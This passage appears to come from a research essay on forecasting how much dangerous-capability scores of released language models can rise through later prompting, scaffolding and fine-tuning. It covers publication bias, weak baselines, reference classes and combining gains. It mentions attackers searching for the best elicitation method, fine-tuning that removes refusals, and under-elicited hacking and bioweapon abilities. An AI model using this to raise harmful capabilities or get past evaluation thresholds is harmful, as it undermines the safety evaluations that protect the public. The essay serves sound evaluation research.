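Hidden headroom depends on the best method someone will find within a budget, not on the average over all techniques. An attacker can read the literature, try several methods on practice tasks and keep whichever works. With the 20 techniques above, the truly best one gains 11.3 points on average, more than both the overall average of 2 and the published average of 8.1. Discarding failed techniques is therefore partly legitimate, as long as the record also includes how many techniques someone had to try.

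People using a technique in practice can't choose tasks to suit it. An attacker who wants to break into a particular network has to attack that one, even if the technique works better on other kinds of problems. Lucky results don't carry over either, unless the attacker can make several attempts and check each one.

The gain from prompt repetition, giving the model the same question twice, depends heavily on the task. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports 47 wins and no losses in 70 combinations of model and benchmark, with reasoning switched off. The largest gains came on two tasks made for the study. On one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21.33% to 97.33%, a log-odds gain of 4.90, which is larger than Project Naptime's and would raise the hypothetical 20% model to 97%. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* describes a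 test of nearly the same technique on 750 standard reasoning problems. Two Llama 3 models improved significantly, and no other model improved by more than 2%. If only the custom task were recorded, it would seem that repeating a prompt could overturn a safety decision.

Emotional prompting is a harder case. Its inventors added phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to a question and claimed a relative improvement of 115%. The replication team found in the inventors' results that the large figures came from reporting the best of 11 phrases. Averaged over all 11, the relative improvement was 4.42% on one group of tasks and 2.58% overall. When the team tested the method on its own problems, scores rose by 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.74).

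This doesn't quite settle the question of headroom. The replication assigned a random phrase to each problem, so it measured the average effect of the phrases, whereas an attacker would look for the best one. The inventors could have supported their claim by choosing a phrase on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Yao and colleagues did this with scaffolds, and most of the gain in average score disappeared.

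### Weak baselines

A technique also looks better when its inventors compare it with a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 claimed wins did this, for example by using a slow numerical method or a far more accurate one that could have run faster at lower accuracy. The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements. They then reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. They mostly chose highly cited articles on simpler problems, so 70% is not an estimate for the whole field. Fluid simulation is also very different from eliciting capabilities from language models, though researchers in both fields have much the same incentives.

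A team of AI agents, such as five copies of a model that debate each other, uses far more computation than one copy answering once. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the advantage vanished or reversed when the single model could also answer several times.

One of the nine studies separates the effect of debate from the effect of using several agents, because its baseline is a vote over the debating agents' first answers. Across 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single answer from one model was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents were right 71.5% of the time after debating. A simple vote over the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate itself lowered accuracy.

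The 7.7 points from voting still count as headroom for a tester who asked only once, but not for one who already takes a vote. A weak baseline therefore leads readers to credit the wrong technique and to think the gain is still available to evaluators who already have it.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both problems in the studies behind their compute-equivalent gains. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 was measured by human raters' preferences, which its training optimised. The gain of 22 from models that write their own coding exercises was measured against a model with no fine-tuning for code, and would have been smaller against a better baseline. They add that researchers are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when it makes their method look good. Compute-equivalent gains can't be calculated without such a comparison, so techniques with modest gains tend to be missing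 from the survey.

Lifland and colleagues tried to correct for the choice of benchmarks by adjusting gains by hand. They split tasks into five kinds, and if a technique helped with only some of them, they recorded a matching fraction of its gain. WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser, had a gain of roughly 20 on question answering. They judged question answering to be worth two fifths of the total, so they recorded 8. They call such adjustments ad hoc, and the fractions are guesses, but recording the full 20 would be a less plausible guess.

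### Academic tests as starting points

*Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, suggests that poor starting points may be common. The audit covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other applied fields. It compares each paper's strongest model with the best one available when the tests were run, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give a test date, so the auditors usually assumed one 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The pooled gap grew by about 4 points a year.

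Weak elicitation distorts a record that compares each model with itself, but the age of the model does not. If academics test a model without reasoning or tools, and a later team turns both on, the record will show a large gain that a competent safety evaluator would already have found. The auditors could rarely tell whether this had happened. Among papers they could read in full, 21.2% of those on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and 5.6% of those on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied.

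An omission doesn't prove that a test was poor, and the auditors did not rerun any of the papers' experiments. To illustrate how far a score could fall, they describe nine successive downgrades that take a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Six of the steps are estimates and the other three also change the model, so the chain can't be used to measure elicitation. The auditors found no significant difference in model strength between papers with negative conclusions about AI and papers with positive ones. This suggests that using outdated models is a general habit rather than a way of making AI appear to fail.

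An evaluator who admits scores with undisclosed settings to a reference class will tend to overestimate what a careful test leaves behind.

### Gains that stay out of sight

Some large gains also go unrecorded. A company that discovers a better scaffold can sell access to it without publishing how it works, and an attacker has good reason to keep one secret. *Frontier Lag* cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI developers on what they disclose. Public research also concentrates on harmless tasks. Few people publish better ways to get a model's help with a pathogen, and Pimpale and colleagues attributed the small gap between scaffolds on hacking tasks to a lack of effort.

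Developers also withdraw closed models, and researchers turn to newer ones. Lifland and colleagues expect people to spend more time on enhancements that suit larger models, which makes it hard to follow any single model for long. They believe they missed many improvements that nobody had measured in a usable form.

Finally, benchmarks saturate. If a model goes from 45 to 50 correct answers on a 50-question test, its true success rate could now be 95% or 99.99%. If we treat the starting rate of 90% as exact, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the log-odds of success rose by at least about 0.6, but we can't put an upper limit on the gain.

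Statisticians call a value censored when they know only a limit on it. If a past model's best public score is 60%, its capability is censored at 60%, because someone may have done better privately or might have done so later. Truncation is worse because the case is missing from the record, so nobody knows to allow for it.

Treating a censored gain as the final one biases the estimate downwards. Suppose the record has ten models with these log-odds gains, where a plus sign means that the model was withdrawn, or the test saturated, before the end of the forecast period:

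0.1, 0.2, 0.2+, 0.3, 0.4+, 0.5, 0.6+, 0.8, 0.9+, 1.5

Only one of the ten recorded gains exceeds 1, which suggests a probability of 10%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, handles the plus signs differently. At each completed gain, it takes the cases that reached at least that value and works out the share that went further. It then multiplies the shares:

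9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.37

The estimated probability of a gain above 1 is 37%, nearly four times the naive figure. This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on ten cases, but the naive figure is clearly too low.

The method assumes that the reason a model's record ends is unrelated to how much the model had left to gain. That is plausible when a developer withdraws a whole generation of models on a schedule. The assumption fails if researchers stopped because they had run out of ideas, which would make 37% too high, or if someone stopped publishing because they had found something valuable, which would make it too low.

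### Corrections and their assumptions

Rerunning both the baseline and the improved method removes the effect of luck in the first result without a statistical model. This works only if the rerun happens regardless of the first result and the test is large enough. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. If the inventors tuned their method on the benchmark, the rerun also needs new tasks.

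Where reruns are too expensive, shrinkage pulls each measured gain towards the average of its class. If the true gains have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the noise has standard deviation *e*, then:

corrected gain = *m* + *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²) × (measured gain − *m*)

In the running example, the fraction is 25/34, or 0.74. A measured gain of 15 points becomes 11.6, and a gain of 5 becomes 4.2, so the largest estimates move the most.

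The formula requires the mean and spread of gains from all the techniques that anyone tried, including the failures, so an analyst has to account for the missing failures before using it. In the example, gains that measured above 5 points average 8.7, with a standard deviation of 3.0. The noise alone has a standard deviation of 3, so an analyst who used only these published gains would wrongly conclude that the techniques hardly differ, and would correct almost every gain to about 8.7.

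Selection models provide one. The statistician Larry Hedges published an influential version in 1992, and Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, developed it further. They describe the filter by a function *p*(*x*), the probability that a study with result *x* is published. The published results for a true effect *θ* then have the density:

published density of *x* = *p*(*x*) × original density of *x* / average of *p* for that *θ*

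Once *p* is known, the analyst can work backwards to the true effects. Andrews and Kasy show two ways to estimate it.

One way to estimate publication bias is to compare original studies with their replications. If strong and weak results were equally likely to be published, a strong original result followed by a weak replication should be as common as the reverse. If the first pattern is ten times as common, strong results are ten times as likely to be published as weak ones. Andrews and Kasy estimate that in experimental economics and psychology, statistically significant results were over 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

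Estimating selective reporting from replications requires that they follow the original protocol on a new sample from the same population. Replications of prompting studies usually don't meet this condition, because the original model is no longer available and the replication uses a newer one. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, tested prompting techniques on 218 programming tasks with successive versions of three model families. Gains shrank or turned negative in newer GPT models but remained substantial in newer Qwen models. A gain that disappears in a replication may therefore have been real on the original model, in which case a selection model would wrongly attribute its disappearance to selective reporting.

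The other way needs only the published studies. Without selection, small studies should give the same results as large ones on average, but with more scatter, so any other pattern is a sign of selection. This assumes that a study's size is unrelated to the true effect. Agent benchmarks are often small because long tasks are expensive, and agents may also gain more from a better scaffold, so small tests could show larger gains even without selection. Too little data is another obstacle. In one medical literature, Andrews and Kasy's estimates were too imprecise to rule out that there was no selection.

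The best remedy is to publish every result. Pre-registration, which Starace used for scaffolds, commits researchers to their comparisons in advance, and reporting every combination serves the same purpose. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 subsets of five scaffold parts, including planning, memory and retrieval, and found that some smaller subset always matched or beat the full set. The full results are useful, but the best of 31 noisy scores will usually beat a single score even if all 32 scaffolds are equally good. The gap between the best smaller subset and the full set was 32% on the small Llama model, probably too large to be luck, but within the noise on Claude Haiku 4.5.

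Even a complete grid contains only methods that its designers knew about, so it can't correct for private gains.

### The net direction

The typical gain recorded on public benchmarks is almost certainly too high. Retests and stronger baselines have repeatedly shrunk published improvements, and in the agent audit they erased 43% of the wins. An evaluator with strong methods should assume a smaller typical gain than the literature reports.

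Large gains are harder to judge. Any single extreme figure in the record is probably due in part to luck or a convenient task. But the record probably undercounts extreme gains, especially in hacking and biology, where the people most likely to find them are the least likely to publish. Lifland and colleagues expected the improvements they had missed to "roughly cancel out" with two upward biases, rising budgets and generous assumptions about combining methods. They had no measurements to support that, and even if the errors cancelled out on average, the upper tail would still be wrong.

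Corrections that lower the estimates are easier to make, because evaluators can rerun published techniques but not secret ones. An evaluator who corrects only for what can be measured will therefore tend to assign too little probability to large gains. The prior should have a lower centre than the raw record but an upper tail at least as wide, and wider for dangerous tasks that few people have studied publicly.

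## Which past cases resemble the model being tested

A case can belong to many reference classes. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Someone could estimate how long he will live from figures for all men, for Englishmen of at least fifty or for all people with tuberculosis, and each would give a different answer. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who introduced the term "reference class" in 1949, advised using the most specific class with reliable data.

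That advice fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) defines the reference-class problem as a case where an individual belongs to two classes and the outcome has a different frequency in each. Suppose the invented model that scored 20% on hacking tasks is a reasoning model whose testers used a plain scaffold. Among earlier reasoning models, perhaps 1 in 20 later gained enough to cross the alarm threshold. Among earlier models tested on hacking with a plain scaffold, perhaps 1 in 4 did. A class of reasoning models tested on hacking with a plain scaffold would be more specific than either, but it may contain two cases or none.

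Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that a probability always depends on a condition, so none of these figures is the model's one real probability. On his account, the model has one probability of a large gain given that it is a reasoning model, and another given that its testers used a plain scaffold. He also argues that the problem affects the main theories of probability, including some that define it as a degree of belief, so an evaluator can't escape it by calling the prior a judgment. Hájek concedes that anyone who has to act must still decide which condition to rely on. An evaluator who publishes a probability should at least name the reference class it came from.

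### Features that could define a class

Seven features plausibly affect how much a tested model has left to gain.

| Feature | Cases it would separate | Why the gains could differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of enhancement | Prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning | Prompts add little to current models, while fine-tuning can remove refusals |
| Task domain | School mathematics, hacking | People have worked much harder on improving scores in some domains |
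| Model generation | Models of 2023, models of 2026 | Newer models already use methods that once raised scores |
| Training to reason | Models that reason unprompted, models that don't | A request to think step by step is redundant for the former |
| Effort before release | One plain scaffold, several tuned ones | A weak baseline leaves more for later users to find |
| Inference budget | 2 million tokens, 100 million | Newer models make better use of large budgets |
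| Time elapsed | Three months, three years | New methods accumulate |

Effort is the hardest to record, because it varies even within one study. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon paper and did lighter work on the others. Small repairs can matter as much as weeks of tuning. In its GPT-4 experiment, METR had to add code to a public ReAct agent to shorten long outputs and stop slow commands, because the agent performed very poorly without it. A team that made these repairs and a team that didn't could both truthfully report that they "used ReAct".

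The rule on attempts also limits which cases are comparable. METR left out some stronger published agents because they submit an answer, learn whether it was right and then try again. METR's tasks do not allow this, so the gains reported for those agents belong in a separate class.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that reinforcement learning lets models do harder tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs productively. The first models to manage such tasks are therefore expensive to run, but the cost of any fixed capability falls fast. A class defined by a budget in dollars may therefore show larger gains over two years than one defined by a budget in tokens. However, some of the fall in cost probably comes from newer models replacing older ones, which doesn't add to the older model's headroom.

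Models from 2026 also differ from 2023 models in several ways at once. Most are trained to reason, and testers give them larger budgets, so a difference in gains between the two groups would not show which feature is responsible.

### Narrow classes, broad classes and partial pooling

If each of the seven features had only three levels, they would define 2,187 classes, and a record of a few dozen cases would leave nearly all of them empty.

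A narrow reference class contains cases that closely resemble the new model, but it may have very few of them. A forecast from three cases depends heavily on which three they are, and three are too few to estimate a 5% chance. A broader class has enough cases to show the shape of the distribution, but many of them may be irrelevant. For example, a hundred gains from prompting GPT-3 on arithmetic would give a precise estimate of how much prompting helps GPT-3 with arithmetic, which is not what the forecast is about.

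Partial pooling, a compromise between the two, applies shrinkage to whole classes instead of single gains. The analyst pulls each narrow class's average towards the average of all the classes. The averages of small classes move a long way, because luck could easily explain why they look unusual, while those of large classes barely move. If the well-documented classes have similar averages, the analyst concludes that the features matter little and pulls all the classes harder than if those averages are far apart.

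Suppose the average log-odds gain is 0.4 across the whole record and 1.2 across three cases of hacking with a plain scaffold. The estimate for a new case in this class would be 0.4 if we ignored the class and 1.2 if we used only the class. Partial pooling might give 0.7 with three cases and 1.1 with 30 cases that have the same average.

This method assumes that, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect larger gains in one class than another. If people have put much less effort into hacking than into coding, pulling the hacking estimate towards the coding average moves it in the wrong direction. The analyst can handle this by using public effort as a predictor, so that a little-studied class moves towards the average for little-studied classes.

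### Whether the easy gains have gone

The choice of reference class matters most for model generation, where people disagree about whether gains in old models help predict gains in new ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" and that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of its abilities at release (quoted in Willison, 2023). Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, argued that such an overhang persists in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*.

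Alfour's case begins with GPT-3. When OpenAI released it, most of the abilities it is now known to have had not been discovered. Companies then put far more research into the next model than into finding out what the last one could do. A model may therefore be well past a danger threshold by the time a test shows that it has crossed it. Alfour argued that evaluators could rule this out only if they were better at elicitation than the AI engineers of the next two, five or ten years. When a critic asked for something useful that current models could do with better elicitation, he replied that failing to think of an example is uninformative unless someone has seriously tried to get more out of a model and failed.

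The most detailed reply estimated that the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Its argument has four steps:

1. Developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding.
2. This training brings out most of what a model can easily do on such tasks, at roughly the inference budget used in training.
3. Messy tasks with goals that are hard to check may still be under-elicited.
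4. Evaluators can assume that better elicitation would make the model about as good at messy tasks as it is at the trained ones, which gives a rough upper limit.

Another critic supported the claim about coding with Claude Opus 4's scores on SWE-bench, which were 67% with only a command line and 74% with a fuller scaffold. That is a log-odds gain of 0.34, close to what METR added to GPT-4. The same critic pointed out that METR's improvements were small compared with OpenAI's own post-training, and doubted that the best scaffold available in three years would help more than waiting six months for a better model. The comparison with waiting matters for forecasting AI in general but not for estimating headroom, because waiting does not improve the weights a developer has already released.

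Step 4 is the weakest. It requires a way to compare difficulty across kinds of task, and it fails if a model is better at something it never practised than at coding. Models get their knowledge of biology, for example, largely from reading during pretraining. According to the reply, models may have unusual superhuman abilities that nobody has yet elicited, and a decent elicitation effort could plausibly make them much more useful for making biological weapons. The reply also includes a guess that spending vast sums on inference might bring forward abilities that would otherwise arrive 6 to 12 months later.

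The two sides disagree less than the post's title suggests. Alfour agreed that the overhang had shrunk in some respects because people had already found the easy improvements. His critics accepted that large gaps may remain on tasks that developers had not optimised for. One of them cited Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop and attributed many of its mistakes to missing scaffolding. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether scores on trained tasks limit performance on other tasks. One commenter suggested that elicitation methods might gradually stop working on more advanced systems, in which case past gains would understate future headroom.

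Starace's hypothesis that the strongest models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds provides a partial test. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold in his GAIA results. It also shows the gap between the two structured scaffolds alone (planner, actor and rater against plan-first), because the plain loop had different tools. The figures leave out runs spoiled by the fault in Anthropic's service.

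| Model | Easier questions, all three scaffolds | Easier, same tools | Harder questions, all three scaffolds | Harder, same tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 1 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

With all three scaffolds, the gap shrinks only on the easier questions as the Claude models get stronger, from Haiku (the weakest) to Opus (the strongest). With the same tools, it shrinks sharply on the harder questions too. The strong Claude models did about equally well with either structured scaffold but much worse with the plain loop.

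The plain loop was the unmodified default agent for GAIA in a public package from the AI Security Institute, so testers in a hurry might well use it. Doing so would have underestimated Opus 4.7's score by 28 points. That gap is evidence against the idea that strong models no longer need elicitation, but the results also suggest that competent scaffolds give them similar scores. Running the models with reasoning off probably widened the gaps. GAIA tests ordinary assistant work, so it can't show whether trained skills limit dangerous ones.

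The structured scaffolds' advantage on the harder questions depended more on the developer than on the model's strength. The planner, actor and rater scaffold clearly beat the plain loop for all three Claude models, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. The developer may therefore belong on the list of features.

If a model has trained heavily on a type of task, the best reference class is recent models with similar training, and gains from 2022 or 2023 should count for little. Those older gains deserve more weight when the task is messy or dangerous, because developers may have optimised current models for such tasks no more than they optimised older models for coding.

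### Choosing a class by backtest

An evaluator can also test candidate classes on past models, as forecasters do with other methods. Such a backtest has five steps:

1. Choose a past model and a date soon after its first evaluation, and hide its later scores.
2. For each candidate class, collect the cases whose outcomes were already known on that date.
3. Use the gains in each class as a forecast distribution for the model.
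4. Reveal the model's later score and measure how good each forecast was.
5. Repeat for many models and compare the totals.

A 12-month forecast made in March 2024 can only use models released by March 2023, because later models had not yet had a full 12 months of gains. Including a model released in January 2024 would require data from after the forecast date.

In *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, Theising (2024) used data on 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm and year, he used the sales growth of at least 20 earlier cases, the reference class, to forecast the firm's growth over the next one, three, five or ten years. He compared 67,420 combinations of features and methods for each forecast period.

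To score a method, Theising found where each firm's actual growth fell among the cases in its class. If 14 out of 20 cases grew no faster than the firm did, the value is 0.7. When forecasts are calibrated, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of firms fall below 0.05, half below 0.5, and so on. He measured the departure from an even spread at nine levels:

Δ = sum of |*Q*(α) − α| for α = 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%

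Here *Q*(α) is the value below which a share α of the results fall. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 4.5 (worst possible). The levels near 0% and 100% give extra weight to extreme outcomes, which an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would also want.

| How Theising chose the class, one-year forecasts | Δ |
| --- | --- |
| Similar on several measures, after statistical compression into a few | 0.0045 |
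| Similar on the best single measure, the six-year change in profit margin | 0.0157 |
| Every firm in the past five years | 0.0454 |
| Similar in sales | 0.0516 |
| Same industry | 0.0653 |

Analysts commonly compare a firm with others in its industry, but that reference class did worse than one containing every firm. An evaluator who assumes that other hacking tests are the right reference class for a hacking test could be making the same mistake, and only a backtest would show it.

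Theising's results also favour a broad set of past cases. The best methods included any case that resembled the firm on at least one measure, not only those that resembled it on all of them. For most forecast periods, they also used 30 years of past data. Adding measures did not reliably help. Using a large set of them without first compressing it gave a score 1.7 to 3.7 times worse than using the best single measure.

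Using 30 years of firms works only if sales growth behaves much the same from one decade to the next, as Theising acknowledges. Language models have no such stable period, and the dispute over the overhang is largely about whether the pattern has already changed. His data also have a survivorship problem, because a forecast can be scored only if the firm still exists to report the outcome. The survival rate was 97% over one year but 48% over ten. Withdrawn models would shrink the sample in an AI backtest in the same way.

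Picking the best of 67,420 methods also makes the winner look better than it is. Theising had between 100,000 and 300,000 forecasts per method, which limits the role of luck. But with 30 past models, an evaluator who tried even a few dozen definitions of similarity would probably find one that fit the outcomes by chance. The evaluator should therefore write down a short list of candidate classes before looking at the outcomes.

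### Proper scoring rules

Theising's measure tests calibration, but a useful forecast should also be sharp, meaning that it concentrates its probability on a narrow range. Calibration alone is not enough to choose between classes, because a class that includes every past model could be perfectly calibrated and still give the same forecast for a hastily tested model and a carefully tested one.

A proper scoring rule rewards both. It assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known, and forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the true probability. The Brier score is a simple example. If *p* is the forecast probability that a model will gain enough to cross its alarm threshold, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it does and *p*² if it doesn't. When the true probability is *q*, the expected penalty is:

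*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the squared term is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster who exaggerates in either direction gets a worse expected score.

Two extensions score the whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier penalties for the question "Will the gain be at most *x*?" over every value of *x*. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual gain, so it severely penalizes overconfidence about extremes. A forecast that uses only past gains gives no probability to anything larger than the largest of them, so a new record brings an infinite penalty.

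Proper scoring rules compare methods fairly only on the same set of forecasts, so Theising didn't use them. Different measures were missing for different firms, and keeping only firms with complete data would have biased the sample. AI records have similar gaps, since many papers don't report the budget or settings. There are so few AI cases, though, that an evaluator could fill in missing details by hand and score every class on the same models.

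Having few past cases limits how well any score can show which reference class gives better forecasts. Suppose one class gives every model a 25% chance of crossing its threshold and another gives 5%. If 2 out of 20 models cross, the average Brier penalties are 0.1125 and 0.0925, so the second class scores better. If 3 cross, the penalties are equal, and if 4 cross, the first class scores better. Forecasts of rare outcomes are even harder to compare. If 50 models each have a 4% chance of a very large gain, there is a 13% chance that none will have one. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that none will have one is 61%.

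### What a backtest on AI models would need

A backtest needs repeated measurements of the same model at fixed intervals, such as 3, 6 and 12 months, using the best methods available each time. The retests need fresh tasks and must go ahead even when nobody expects a gain. METR labelled each version separately in its GPT-4 experiment, as a backtest requires, but the experiment covered only one line of models, and a backtest would need dozens.

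Researchers could build part of this record now with open-weight models. They could test models released in 2023, 2024 and 2025 with the methods of each model's own time, and retest the same weights with the methods available 6, 12 and 18 months later. One of Alfour's critics asked whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match today's models with maximum elicitation, and these retests would answer this for open models. For closed models, developers would need to keep old versions available to testers.

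Models that improve together aren't independent evidence. If a new scaffold raises the scores of 30 models in the same month, a backtest on those models mostly measures the effect of one event. Researchers should count the inventions behind the gains as well as the models, and test each reference class on periods that weren't used to build it.

Roth and Tolbert offer a way to choose which models to retest first. They show that, given enough cases, two forecasting methods that often disagree by a wide margin can't both remain consistent with the evidence. An analyst collects the cases where one method's forecasts are well above the other's and compares both with the average outcome in those cases. At least one method must be wrong, so the analyst corrects it and repeats the process until few large disagreements remain. This can't establish the right probability for a single model, but it can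 show which reference class gives better forecasts across many models. Forecasts based on recent reasoning models and forecasts based on hacking tests would disagree most about reasoning models tested on hacking, so retesting those models would help most in showing which class forecasts better.

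## How gains combine and grow over time

Most recorded gains come from one technique at a time, but someone who wants the most out of a released model will use every technique that helps. The separate gains don't simply add up. Some techniques stack, such as a larger token budget and a scaffold that can use it. Others overlap, such as a prompt and a scaffold that both make the model check its work. Still others help only certain models. Chain of thought, for example, raised the scores of large models but lowered those of some small ones.

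Suppose that users of the hypothetical model that started at 20% later find a scaffold worth 0.5 in log-odds, a fine-tuning recipe worth 0.4 and a prompt worth 0.3. If the three gains overlap completely, the total is 0.5 and the model reaches 29%. If they add up in full, the total is 1.2 and the model reaches 45%, close to the alarm threshold of 50%. Davidson and colleagues gave examples of researchers combining enhancements, but left open how large the total gain would be.

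### A forecast of the total

In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues made the most direct attempt to estimate how much more capable a model with open or stolen weights becomes as people invent new enhancements for it. The work was part of risk assessment at the organisation SaferAI. They took compute-equivalent gains from the survey by Davidson's team, added more techniques and dated each technique by its publication. They adjusted the gains from narrow techniques by hand so that each figure applied to an "average task".

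The techniques fell into five categories, each with a running total. When a technique joined a category, Lifland's team guessed how well it would combine with the earlier ones and expressed the guess as an exponent on the smaller gain. An exponent of 1 multiplies the two gains in full, and an exponent of 0 leaves out the smaller one. Putting worked examples in the prompt had a gain of 26 and chain of thought a gain of 3, so with an exponent of 0.5 the prompting total became 26 × 3^0.5 ≈ 45.

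To combine the categories, they sorted the totals from largest (*C*₀) to smallest (*C*₄) and applied a single constant *M*:

total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴)

The largest category counts in full, and each later one counts for less. With *M* = 0.6 and the totals for October 2023, the formula works out as follows:

| Category | Total gain | Exponent | Contribution |
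| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data (fine-tuning on better examples) | 169 | 1 | 169 |
| Solution choice (picking the best of several answers) | 161 | 0.6 | 21.1 |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3 |
| Tools | 16 | 0.1296 | 1.4 |

The product of the unrounded contributions is about 45,500. Taken literally, this means a model with every enhancement would do as well on the average task as a plain model trained with about 45,500 times the compute.

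The result depends heavily on *M*, which Lifland's team called arbitrary. They set *M* to 0.6 partly by trying several combinations and taking the median of what seemed right. They also fitted a trend line to the totals at each date and gave its slope for four values of *M* that they considered defensible.

| *M* | Total gain, October 2023 | Growth per year, in orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
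| 0.3 | 1,240 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 45,500 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 1.6 |

Multiplying the five totals in full would give 862 million. The total rose from 26 in May 2020 to 45,500 in October 2023, or 3.2 orders of magnitude in 3.4 years, which agrees with the slope for *M* = 0.6.

The uncertainty in the slope matters more the longer a model stays in use. For a closed model that its developer retests every six months, the range of slopes implies a 2- to 6-fold gain between tests. For an open model three years after release, it implies a 63- to 63,000-fold gain.

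The total also depends on how the analyst draws the categories. One category with a gain of 100 contributes 100 if it comes first, while two categories with gains of 10 together contribute only 10 × 10^0.6 ≈ 40. The published table also has an unexplained jump in the data total, from 30 to 134, at a technique with an exponent of 0, which should have left the total at 30. Without the jump, the data total would end at about 38, and the formula would give roughly 19,400.

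The form of the rule is still useful because taking logarithms turns it into a weighted sum, so an evaluator can apply the same discount to gains in log-odds. For the invented model, *M* = 0.6 gives a total gain of 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.3 ≈ 0.85, which raises the score from 20% to 37%.

### Why the forecasters distrusted it

Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the trend too seriously, and most of their reasons suggest that it is too steep. One is that spending on enhancements has risen. Their definition limits an enhancement to 100 times the normal inference cost. Verification, which rates 100 candidate answers, exceeds that limit on its own. Using the LATS scaffold to write those candidates would multiply the two costs, so nobody could get the full combined gain within the limit.

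The trend also combines measurements from different models, while the forecast is for one fixed model as methods improve. Later techniques should add less and less to that model.

Gains on some tasks probably have a ceiling as well. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. GPT-4's training took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2's, so this would cap GPT-2's gain on the task at less than 10,000. The forecast's total for October 2023 is already above that cap.

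They had one piece of evidence in the other direction. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, they estimated a gain of about 4 from the ReAct loop and about 400 from LATS. Their estimate for the two together was about 1,850, slightly more than the product of 1,600, though they had expected LATS to make ReAct nearly redundant. The estimates come from a line fitted to only two models, so the agreement may be luck.

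They concluded that someone should run the experiments. Much of the code was already free online, so a researcher could test each combination of techniques on one fixed model and forecast its raw score.

### Experiments that combine techniques

Researchers have since run several such experiments, mostly in 2026. The combined gain is usually larger than the best single gain but smaller than the sum of the individual gains.

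Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, tested a scaffold and fine-tuning, separately and together, on two small open-weight models. The models wrote travel plans, which a program scored from 0 to 1. A language model repeatedly rewrote the scaffold on 48 tasks, and the team then fine-tuned each small model on its own best runs with the improved scaffold. The table gives scores on 72 tasks used in neither step.

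| Model | Neither | Scaffold only | Fine-tuning only | Both | If the gains added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.379 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.449 | 0.573 |

Fine-tuning added to the scaffold's gains on the smaller model but served as a substitute for the scaffold on the larger one. The smaller model often got stuck in loops and submitted a plan only 55% of the time. The scaffold raised that to 90%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 97%. The larger model already submitted a plan nearly every time, so its main weakness was poor plans, which both methods reduced. Some overlap between their gains was likely because the fine-tuning data came from runs with the improved scaffold. Fine-tuning on independent data might add more to the scaffold's gains.

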